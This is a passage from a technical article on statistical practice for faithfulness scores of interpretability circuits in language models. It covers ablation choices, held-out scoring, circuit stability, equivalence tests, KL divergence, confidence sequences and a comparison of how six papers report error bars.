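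The choice between mean and resample ablation can matter even more. In another of Miller and colleagues' tests, a circuit in Pythia-2.8B had to recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation of the whole model left accuracy at about 33%, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation reduced it to 0% because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. The circuit's accuracy was also 0% under resample ablation. In this test, a low score under resample ablation therefore means the circuit couldn't overcome contrary evidence, which is harder than working without evidence.

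In a tiny model built to run a known program, the type of ablation determines whether the circuit must include a particular connection. The model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and the connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. Resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. For IOI, they suggest zero ablation to study how the model comes to produce a name at all, and mean ablation to study what determines which of the names it produces.

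Reporting the score under two or three ablations, each with its own interval, is more informative than reporting a single interval meant to cover all reasonable methods. A single interval would require a population of methods and a probability for each, and nobody has a principled way to choose them. The seven published studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed each used a different combination of choices.

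### Scoring a circuit on the prompts that selected it

A circuit usually scores better on the prompts used to find it than on new ones. How important a component looks in a sample depends partly on chance, so choosing the components that look best tends to favour those whose importance the sample overestimates.

Suppose 20 candidate circuits all have a true ratio of 0.80, and a researcher scores them on 100 prompts with the spread used in the running example. If the candidates' residuals have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier comparison of two circuits, the highest score will average about 0.83. If the residuals are uncorrelated, it will average about 0.88. An ordinary interval around the highest score is centred too high because its formula assumes that the researcher chose the circuit before seeing the data. Discovery algorithms choose among thousands of edges, so the number of possible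 circuits is far larger than 20.

Scoring the chosen circuit on held-out prompts removes this bias, provided those prompts play no part in choosing the circuit or its size. Bertolazzi and colleagues, for example, tested their arithmetic circuits on separate pairs of prompts, but they added edges until the score on those pairs was between 99% and 101%, so the final score was certain to fall in that range. An unbiased estimate would need a third set of pairs. If the claim extends to new templates, the held-out set also needs templates that were not used to choose the circuit.

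A held-out interval still describes only one fixed circuit. To learn how much the result depends on the discovery data, a researcher has to repeat the whole discovery:

1. Redraw the discovery prompts with replacement, or redraw whole templates if the claim extends beyond them.
2. Run the full search again, including any step that chooses the circuit's size.
3. Score the new circuit on a separate test set.
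4. Repeat many times, and record both the scores and the edges.

The spread of these scores shows how faithful a circuit the method tends to find with this much data, while the held-out interval estimates how faithful the published circuit is.

### What happens when researchers repeat the discovery

Méloux and colleagues repeated circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap datasets, using three models (GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version) and three tasks (IOI, subject–verb agreement and predicting a later year). They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets from the same generator.

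They measure faithfulness by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. Circuit error isn't a ratio of effects, so a small logit difference can't inflate it, and an error of 0.44 doesn't correspond to a faithfulness ratio of 56%.

| How the data changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
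| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of 100 edges each, a Jaccard index of 0.561 means that they share about 72 edges.

The rows aren't fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject–verb prompts, on which the Llama circuits had errors of 74% to 80%. For the five combinations of model and task with detailed results for all three methods, the average errors are 0.38 for bootstrapping, 0.16 for new datasets and 0.15 for paraphrasing, and the Jaccard indices are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. Most of paraphrasing's apparent advantage over new datasets in circuit error therefore comes from omitting the subject–verb task.

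The gap between bootstrapping and new datasets is harder to explain. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But a new dataset contains sampling noise too, and a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing one. Two bootstrap averages should therefore differ about as much as two averages from new datasets of the same size. Yet on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit error was 66% with bootstrapping and 15% with new datasets. The experiments may have differed in another way, such as dataset size, so the figure of 0.561 may overstate how much circuits change when researchers collect new data.

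The results for individual models show that stable circuits and stable scores are different things:

| Model and task, with bootstrapping | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1.00 | 8% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.33 | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% |

On the later-year task, a Jaccard index of 0.33 means that two circuits of equal size share only half their edges, yet the circuit error had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across the bootstrap datasets. A score can therefore have a narrow interval even when it is very uncertain which edges belong in the circuit. In the last row, by contrast, the circuits overlapped fairly well but disagreed with the model on most prompts.

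Changing the settings of the discovery algorithm had a similar effect. For the same instruction-tuned model and later-year task, six of the seven settings that Méloux and colleagues compared gave errors of 19% or 20%. But the circuits' overlap with a typical circuit, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.086 to 1.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Of the eight combinations of model and task with detailed bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard. A fixed threshold is harder to meet for small circuits, and some of the IOI circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama had only about seven edges. If two seven-edge circuits differ by a single edge, they share six of their eight distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.75, which is below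 the threshold. The index also counts every edge equally, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, so a change to a core edge lowers it as much as a change to the least important one.

Some of the instability comes from the algorithm rather than the model. Méloux and colleagues used fast methods that estimate each edge's importance from gradients. When they measured edge importance in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With the simplest fast method, it often exceeded the mean.

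Wu and colleagues reduced this noise with a more precise estimate. The usual method moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies it by the total change in an edge's activation. Their version multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, kept the templates separate, and compared the resulting circuits in four models. The new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as the old method's, and often more, and were similarly faithful. Better estimates can make the choice of edges more repeatable, but they don't remove the differences between templates.

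## Judging faithfulness without dividing

Many claims about a circuit don't require a ratio. A researcher can test whether a circuit recovers at least 80% of the model's effect, or matches the model to within a stated margin, using averages that involve no division. These tests don't become unstable when the full model's effect is small.

### Testing a threshold

If E[x] is positive, the ratio of means exceeds a threshold τ exactly when the average of y − τ·x is above zero. The researcher therefore calculates y − τ·x for every prompt and runs an ordinary one-sided t test on the results. The strong case of the running example gives:

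| τ | Average of y − τ·x | Standard error | t | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.133 | 1.50 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.135 | 2.60 | 0.005 |

The circuit recovers an estimated 87% of the effect. At the 5% level, the researcher can conclude that it recovers more than 75%, but cannot conclude that it recovers more than 80%. If the true values equalled the estimates, the researcher would need about 275 prompts for an 80% chance of passing the test at τ = 0.80.

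Fieller's method applies the same statistic to every possible ratio. Here, the highest threshold that passes at the 5% level is about 0.79, which is a one-sided lower confidence limit for the ratio. Reporting this limit lets readers apply their own threshold.

As before, the standard error has to account for prompts that share a template. With 20 templates of 5 prompts each and an intraclass correlation of 0.3, t at τ = 0.75 falls from 2.60 to 1.75, and p rises to about 0.05.

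### Ruling out over-recovery

A circuit that has a larger effect than the full model also passes a threshold test. When the model's average effect is 0.3 and the circuit's is 1.0, t at τ = 0.80 is 5.7, even though the circuit matches the model poorly.

An equivalence test adds an upper limit. For margins of 75% and 125%, the researcher tests whether the average of y − 0.75x is above zero and whether the average of y − 1.25x is below zero, and claims equivalence only if both results are significant at the 5% level. The chance of a false claim is still at most about 5%, because if the claim is false, at least one of the two statements must be false too. In the strong case, t is 2.60 for the lower limit and −7.60 for the upper limit, so the circuit passes.

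Passing both tests also shows that the model has an average effect to reproduce, since E[y] can lie above 0.75·E[x] and below 1.25·E[x] only if E[x] is positive. With 100 prompts and the spread in the running example, no circuit can pass unless x̄ is at least 0.95, or 4.7 standard errors from zero. A weak behaviour therefore makes the equivalence test inconclusive. The threshold test alone does not show that E[x] is positive, and if E[x] is negative, an average of y − τ·x above zero means that the ratio is below τ. The researcher therefore has to check the sign of E[x] separately.

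Errors on different prompts can still cancel in both tests. To prevent this, a researcher can test whether the average of |y − x| − 0.25·|x| is below zero. In the earlier two-prompt example (errors of +2 and −2 on effects of 4), this average is 2 − 1 = 1, so the circuit fails.

### The gap in logits

The simplest undivided score is the average gap, y − x, with an ordinary confidence interval.

| Case | Average gap in logits | 95% interval |
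|---|---|---|
| Strong | −0.40 | −0.66 to −0.14 |
| Weak | −0.10 | −0.36 to 0.16 |
| Very weak | −0.06 | −0.32 to 0.20 |

The interval is equally wide in all three cases, whereas the Fieller set grows from a narrow interval to the whole number line. The gap also doesn't depend on which baseline the researcher subtracts, because the baseline cancels:

(patched − corrupted) − (clean − corrupted) = patched − clean

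In the earlier IOI example, changing the baseline raised the ratio from 87% to 94%, but the gap was 0.46 logits both times.

But a small gap isn't enough to show that a circuit is faithful. In the very weak case, a circuit with no effect would have a gap of about −0.30, which is inside the interval. The same gap can also mean different things for different tasks. A shortfall of 0.46 is 13% of an effect of 3.56 but 92% of an effect of 0.5. Comparing models is harder still, because one model's logits may be more spread out than another's.

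### KL divergence and agreement rates

The logit difference depends on only two tokens. KL divergence compares the whole set of output probabilities:

KL = Σ p·log(p/q)

Here p is the full model's probability for a token, q is the circuit's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise, so errors on different prompts can't cancel. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) made it the default score in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the model's output and removes a connection if doing so raises the average KL divergence by less than a set amount.

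KL divergence counts overshooting the full model as an error, while a high logit difference doesn't reveal whether a circuit has overshot. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the logit difference as the score, ACDC missed the heads that lower the correct name's logit. It found them with KL divergence, but only when the permitted increase in divergence was very small.

KL divergence also counts changes unrelated to the task. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" 0.02, and the circuit halves both and raises all other tokens in proportion. The logit difference is unchanged, so the raw ratio is 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.20. It is hard to judge whether 0.20 is large without a baseline, such as the KL divergence after ablating the whole model.

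KL divergence also has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the circuit gives zero probability to any token to which the model gives a nonzero probability. The formula that turns logits into probabilities never produces a zero in theory, but a computer stores a number as zero when it is too small for the number format, an error called underflow. Wu and colleagues got infinite values this way with Pythia-160M, in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and reported only logit and probability differences in their main results. A single infinite value makes the average infinite, so there is no interval to report. Calculating log-probabilities directly from the logits usually avoids the zeros, though a few prompts with very large KL values can still dominate the average.

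An agreement rate is easier to interpret. It counts a match whenever the circuit gives the same answer as the model, even if that answer is wrong, and it equals 100% minus the circuit error that Méloux and colleagues used. Geng and colleagues measured 99% agreement for the published IOI circuit on 100 prompts, using resample ablation. If this were 99 matches in 100 independent runs, the 95% interval would be 94.6% to 99.8% by Wilson's method, which suits shares near 100%. The published Python documentation circuit agreed with its model only 34% of the time.

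Agreement doesn't measure how far the chosen answer's logit exceeds the alternative's. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to 3.10, the model still answers "Mary", but a much smaller change can reverse the answer when the two names are nearly tied. Scores based on probabilities or logits can therefore rank circuits differently from agreement rates. For pairs of equally large circuits under resample ablation, Geng and colleagues counted how often each of three scores was better for the circuit that performed worse on new prompts.

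| Score | Edited versions of known circuits, 14 tasks | Circuits from discovery algorithms, 4 language-model tasks |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.7% | 18.0% |
| Logit difference | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Probability difference | 5.2% | 17.6% |

No score was best in both columns. Many of the reversals in the last column may be noise, because the average loss was only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, depending on the algorithm, and each test set had 100 prompts.

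Undivided scores still depend on the ablation. Geng and colleagues took 100 reversals that held up on two sets of prompts and restored some of the original activations outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of activations that made KL divergence rank the better circuit higher. They tried up to 50 sets per case, which made success easier, but a set counted only if it also worked on held-out prompts.

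### Bounded scores and repeated checking

All the intervals so far assume that the researcher fixes the number of prompts in advance, but people often look at the results during an experiment and stop when the answer seems clear. If a researcher checks an ordinary 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points, it has about a 19% chance of excluding the true value at least once.

Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity (July 2026), uses confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every sample size at once. Researchers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop at any point. Every score must lie between 0 and 1, and researchers must declare the estimand, including the distribution of interventions.

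The simpler version starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a margin that depends only on the number of samples n and the permitted error δ:

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

With 2,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.030. To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee divides δ among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²) so that the shares add up to δ. This raises the margin at 2,000 samples to the 0.070 quoted earlier.

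The other version uses betting. For each candidate average m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next score will be above m or that it will be below m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler has reached $20. When scores vary little, the gambler reaches $20 quickly for wrong values of m, which is why the betting margin on IOI was only about 0.005.

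For the IOI measurements, Asiaee copied the clean activations of each set of heads into corrupted runs. The table shows how many samples each set needed before the lower limit reached 0.90 or 0.95, with a maximum of 2,000.

| Heads | Average recovery | 0.90, Hoeffding | 0.90, betting | 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | Not reached | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | Not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
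| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding version didn't reach 0.95 for any set. In one coverage simulation with an image classifier, Asiaee checked the 95% betting intervals after every 10 samples and stopped as soon as they excluded a chosen value. The intervals still contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

The IOI score still involves division because it averages clipped ratios. Clipping hides over-recovery, so a clipped average can't support an equivalence claim. Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values may come from interventions that push the model into unnatural states. Confidence sequences also exist for unbounded scores, but they need further assumptions, such as about how heavy the tails are.

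The framework also works with scores calculated without division, such as disagreement between two models' answers. Asiaee used this score to compare the image classifier with compressed versions of it, after replacing some internal values in both models with values from another image. One compressed version agreed with the original 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. These figures are hard to interpret without the replacement rate.

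### Tests for a fixed circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests several claims about a given circuit. One is equivalence, which means that the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often. The null hypothesis is that the circuit outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of prompts, and the circuit passes unless the test rejects this hypothesis.

A small sample therefore makes this test easier to pass and the equivalence test described above harder to pass. If a circuit outperforms the model on 6 of 20 prompts, p is about 0.26 and the circuit passes. At the same rate on 200 prompts, p is about 0.002 and it fails. The size of the differences doesn't affect the result, so a circuit that falls short by 0.001 logits on every prompt fails, while one with large errors passes if half of them are in each direction. Two circuits built into models by design passed,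 and all four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models failed, including the IOI circuit.

The paper's sufficiency test instead checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, using the paper's undivided score, the average squared gap. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the circuit has to beat at least 96 of them. The IOI circuit did so even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections. The random circuits give the gap a point of comparison, but the p-value reflects only the random choice of circuits, not how much the result would change with new prompts.

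### What to report beside the ratio

There are still good reasons to report the ratio. It has no units, and a reader who can't judge a gap of 0.46 logits will understand 87%. Much of the earlier work on circuits reports ratios, so leaving it out would make comparisons harder. Wu and colleagues criticize scores on single prompts but still find the ratio useful for tracking how a circuit improves as it grows.

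The problems arise mainly when the ratio appears alone. A short table can supply what is missing, as in these two cases from the running example:

| Quantity, with 95% interval | Strong case | Very weak case |
|---|---|---|
| Full-model effect (logits) | 3.00 (2.61 to 3.39) | 0.30 (−0.09 to 0.69) |
| Circuit effect (logits) | 2.60 (2.17 to 3.03) | 0.24 (−0.19 to 0.67) |
| Gap (logits) | −0.40 (−0.66 to −0.14) | −0.06 (−0.32 to 0.20) |
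| Ratio of means, with Fieller set | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.95) | 0.80 (every number) |
| Equivalence test, 75% to 125% | Passed (p = 0.005) | Not passed (p = 0.46) |

The ratios in the two columns are similar, but only the strong case supports a claim about faithfulness. The caption should give the ablation, the baseline, and the numbers of prompts and templates. An agreement rate is a useful extra row when the claim is about the model's answers. Publishing x and y for every prompt would let readers run any of these tests with their own thresholds.

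## How often papers report the uncertainty

Nobody seems to have counted how many interpretability papers give a confidence interval for a faithfulness score. Méloux and colleagues write that researchers seldom report circuit results with uncertainty estimates or stability analyses, but they give no figures. Their statement covers uncertainty about both which components belong in a circuit and the circuit's score.

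*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability claims without uncertainty estimates to a clinical trial that reports effect sizes without confidence intervals. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. Because they hadn't corrected for testing many brain regions at once, they found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Similarly, many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

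An interval could expose some of these false findings. A model with random weights should have no average preference for the correct name in an IOI prompt, so its true full-model effect would be about zero. Dividing by the measured effect could still give a high score such as 80%, but the Fieller set would be infinite in about 95% of samples. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues go further and ask for confidence sets over the explanations themselves, which for circuits would mean reporting every circuit the data can't rule out.

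### Counts of related practices

*NIPS – Not Even Wrong?* (2018), a systematic review of machine learning papers on new algorithms, found that 32% calculated confidence intervals for their performance measures and only 3% formally tested the new algorithm against a suitable baseline. These figures are old and concern a different kind of measurement, so they don't show how often interpretability papers report uncertainty.

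The review also found that none of the papers that reported intervals cited or derived the formula they used. For a ratio, the choice of formula can change the conclusion. In the weak case of the running example, the delta method excludes zero and Fieller's method includes it.

Two audits of interpretability papers examined issues other than uncertainty reporting. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) measured how often claims went beyond the evidence in 16 circuit-discovery papers, with a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, as the primary annotator. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims.

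Lin and Liu's method shows what counting reported intervals would involve. One person first coded ten deliberately chosen papers. Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using the title, abstract and details such as the venue and year. The two coders agreed 57% of the time on how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, compared with about 42% expected by chance. They disagreed, for example, over whether informal remarks about limitations counted as disclosure.

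Coders looking for intervals would have to make a similar decision about an unlabelled "±". They would also need the full text, because intervals usually appear in tables, captions and appendices. Lin and Liu published their coding rules and the evidence for each paper so that others can challenge individual decisions. Anyone counting intervals should do the same.

### Six papers compared

The table below compares six deliberately chosen papers from 2025 and 2026. They aren't a random sample, so the share that report confidence intervals isn't an estimate of how common they are in the field.

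One of them, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), uses the ratio to study a single token position instead of a circuit. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied how models rate their confidence in an answer with phrases such as "highly likely". They replaced the answer's tokens with averages, which made the model's confidence collapse, then restored the original activations at one position to see how much confidence returned.

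| Paper | Ratio | Order of averaging | Sample | Spread or interval | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Logit difference recovered | Divide first | 1,000 held-out pairs for each of 8 templates | ± values, not always labelled | Probably templates |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Recovery from patching one position | Not stated | 200 trials | None for the ratio; standard errors for some undivided measures | Trials |
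| Seth and colleagues | Baseline-subtracted ratio | Not stated | Usually 256 examples | None for the ratio; average overlap of circuits from three data samples | Discovery data |
| Ye and colleagues | Fall in preference divided by original preference | Divide first | 100 questions per task, with up to five corrupted versions of each | 95% BCa intervals | Questions or corrupted versions (not specified) |
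| Asiaee | Recovery clipped to between 0 and 1 | Divide first | Up to 2,000 samples | 95% confidence sequences | Prompts and interventions |
| Méloux and colleagues | None; share of prompts on which circuit and model differ | No division | 100 resampled datasets | Standard deviation divided by the mean | Discovery data, and so the circuit |

Of the six papers, only Ye et al. and Asiaee give intervals for a ratio, and both divide before averaging, so none gives an interval for a ratio of means.

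Kumaran et al. and Seth et al. define their ratios using a single symbol for each run's result, such as the logit difference. Readers can't tell whether that symbol means the result on one prompt or the average over all prompts. Bertolazzi et al. avoid this ambiguity by writing the sum over prompts outside the fraction.

Seth and colleagues handle undefined ratios well. For six models on two tasks, they divided each circuit's effect by that of a random circuit of the same size. In seven of the 12 combinations, the random circuit's effect was zero or negative, so they printed a symbol in the table instead of the ratio, which shows readers where the division failed.

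Some papers calculate uncertainty but don't report it for each score. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* lists dozens of scores in an appendix, from −0.47 to 1.25, as single numbers. Its separate threshold for resampling variation helps with the main comparisons, but readers have no intervals for comparing other scores in the appendix.

### What the error bars show

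An error bar is hard to interpret unless the authors say what it measures. Bertolazzi and colleagues report a score of 78.60% ± 7.46% for a 49-edge circuit in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and the table's caption doesn't define the "±". Depending on its meaning, the 95% interval for the average score could be any of these:

| Meaning of ± 7.46 | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation across 8 templates | 72.4% to 84.8% |
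| Standard error across 8 templates | 61.0% to 96.2% |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 71.1% to 86.1% |
| Standard deviation across 8,000 independent pairs | 78.4% to 78.8% |

The first is the most likely, because the caption of their accuracy table defines "±" as the standard deviation across templates.

Even a labelled standard deviation can hide a single outlying result. In the accuracy table, Phi-3-Mini scores 89.51% ± 26.75% at detecting one type of arithmetic error. Seven templates at 99% and one at 23% would produce almost the same figures. With only eight templates, listing every result would be more informative.

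An error bar computed from individual prompts may show the standard deviation across prompts or the standard error of the mean. Kumaran and colleagues label several of their error bars as standard errors and give the number of trials. With 200 trials, a bar extending one standard error each way has about 68% coverage, so a 95% interval would be about twice as long.

The reported number of trials should include only distinct ones. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues copied activations between trials and needed 400 trials in which the model had low confidence, but they had only 221, so they sampled with replacement. A standard error calculated as if all 400 were independent would be too small by a factor of about 1.7 if repeated trials always gave the same result.

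**Spread across random seeds.** A seed is a number that determines a program's random choices. It might control which prompts the program draws, which replacement activations it uses or how it trains a model, so "three seeds" is ambiguous unless the authors specify what changed. Seth and colleagues used seeds 42, 43 and 44 to draw three samples of data for discovering circuits. With only three results, even if they are normally distributed, an interval of one standard error either side of the mean covers the true mean only 58% of the time, and a 95% interval needs to extend 4.3 standard errors.

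The standard deviation of a metric across bootstrap datasets already estimates the metric's standard error. Dividing it by the square root of the number of datasets would be a mistake, because researchers could then make the error bar as short as they liked by resampling more.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Like other ratios, it can mislead when the denominator is small. Circuit error varied much less in absolute terms with paraphrased prompts than with bootstrapping, with implied standard deviations of roughly 0.020 and 0.054. But the coefficient was slightly higher with paraphrasing (0.134 versus 0.123) because the average error was much lower (0.150 versus 0.440). Reporting the standard deviation itself avoids this confusion.

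### Reasons for leaving the interval out

Some effects are so large that no plausible interval would change the conclusion. Kumaran and colleagues recovered 24.3% of the model's confidence by patching the token just after the answer, but −1.4% by patching the next token. Even if recovery had a standard deviation of 100 percentage points across trials, with 200 trials the difference of 25.7 points would exceed its margin of error, which would be about 20 points if the two sets of results were independent. The 24.3% figure is probably somewhat too high, because it comes from the most effective of the 22 layers they tested.

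The same argument fails for smaller differences. Seth and colleagues found two IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B, one made of whole components and one of individual neurons. With zero ablation, the circuits scored 0.346 and 0.241. If the residuals had the same spread as in the strong case, 256 examples would give each score a margin of about 0.10. The difference of 0.105 would be significant only if the two circuits' residuals had a correlation above about 0.4. Seth and colleagues could check this from the effects on individual prompts, which readers don't have.

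A large difference between two circuits' scores also doesn't show that one discovery method is better. On IOI in GPT-2 small, circuits from two related algorithms scored 0.883 and 0.217 with zero ablation. Variation between test prompts is very unlikely to explain that gap, but each algorithm produced only one circuit, from one sample of discovery data. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their studies used a single seed, which limits their statistical power.

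Prompts for template-based tasks are easy to produce, so researchers can often test enough of them to make the error negligible, provided there are enough templates. But they still need the standard error to know when they have tested enough, and calculating it requires no further runs of the model.

Usable prompts can also be hard to get. In their study of how a model refuses harmful requests, Seth and colleagues could use only 265 of 334 records to compare clean and corrupted prompts. Kumaran and colleagues ran out of low-confidence trials even with a large public set of trivia questions.

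Computing time is a better reason to omit some kinds of uncertainty. A bootstrap for a fixed circuit reuses existing measurements, but repeating the discovery means running the whole search again. In Seth and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, one search and evaluation took 87 seconds with their recommended algorithm and 3,322 seconds with ACDC, so 100 repetitions would take about 2.4 hours and 92 hours. An early study can reasonably skip these repetitions if its authors say that their interval treats the circuit as fixed.

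Researchers may also omit intervals because their work is exploratory, which is reasonable while they are looking for ideas to test later. If they try many circuits and keep the best one, an ordinary interval around its score could give false confidence. Asiaee points out that single estimates from a fixed sample can also mislead when researchers keep refining their hypotheses. But a paper that claims a circuit passes a threshold or outperforms another needs fresh prompts and an interval.

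An ordinary interval would also have been inappropriate for Bertolazzi and colleagues' first set of circuits, because their stopping rule guaranteed a score close to 100%. They reported the rule, which is more useful than an interval.

### What to report

Most of the gaps in the six papers would take only a sentence or an extra column to fill. A paper that reports a faithfulness ratio should give:

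1. The formula, with the averaging written out, so that readers can tell a ratio of means from a mean of ratios.
2. The number of distinct prompts and templates, and the number of repeated runs or corrupted versions per prompt.
3. A 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, or the reason for leaving it out.
4. The meaning of every "±" and error bar, including what the researchers redrew and what they kept fixed.
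5. Whether the prompts used for the score also influenced the choice of circuit, its size or the layer reported.
6. Any undefined ratios or infinite intervals, kept in the table with the two averages.

For the strong case, a caption could cover most of this in a few lines: "Faithfulness is 0.87 (average circuit effect divided by average full-model effect), with a 95% Fieller interval of 0.78 to 0.95 from 100 independent prompts not used to find the circuit. The interval reflects variation between prompts, with the circuit and the ablation held fixed."
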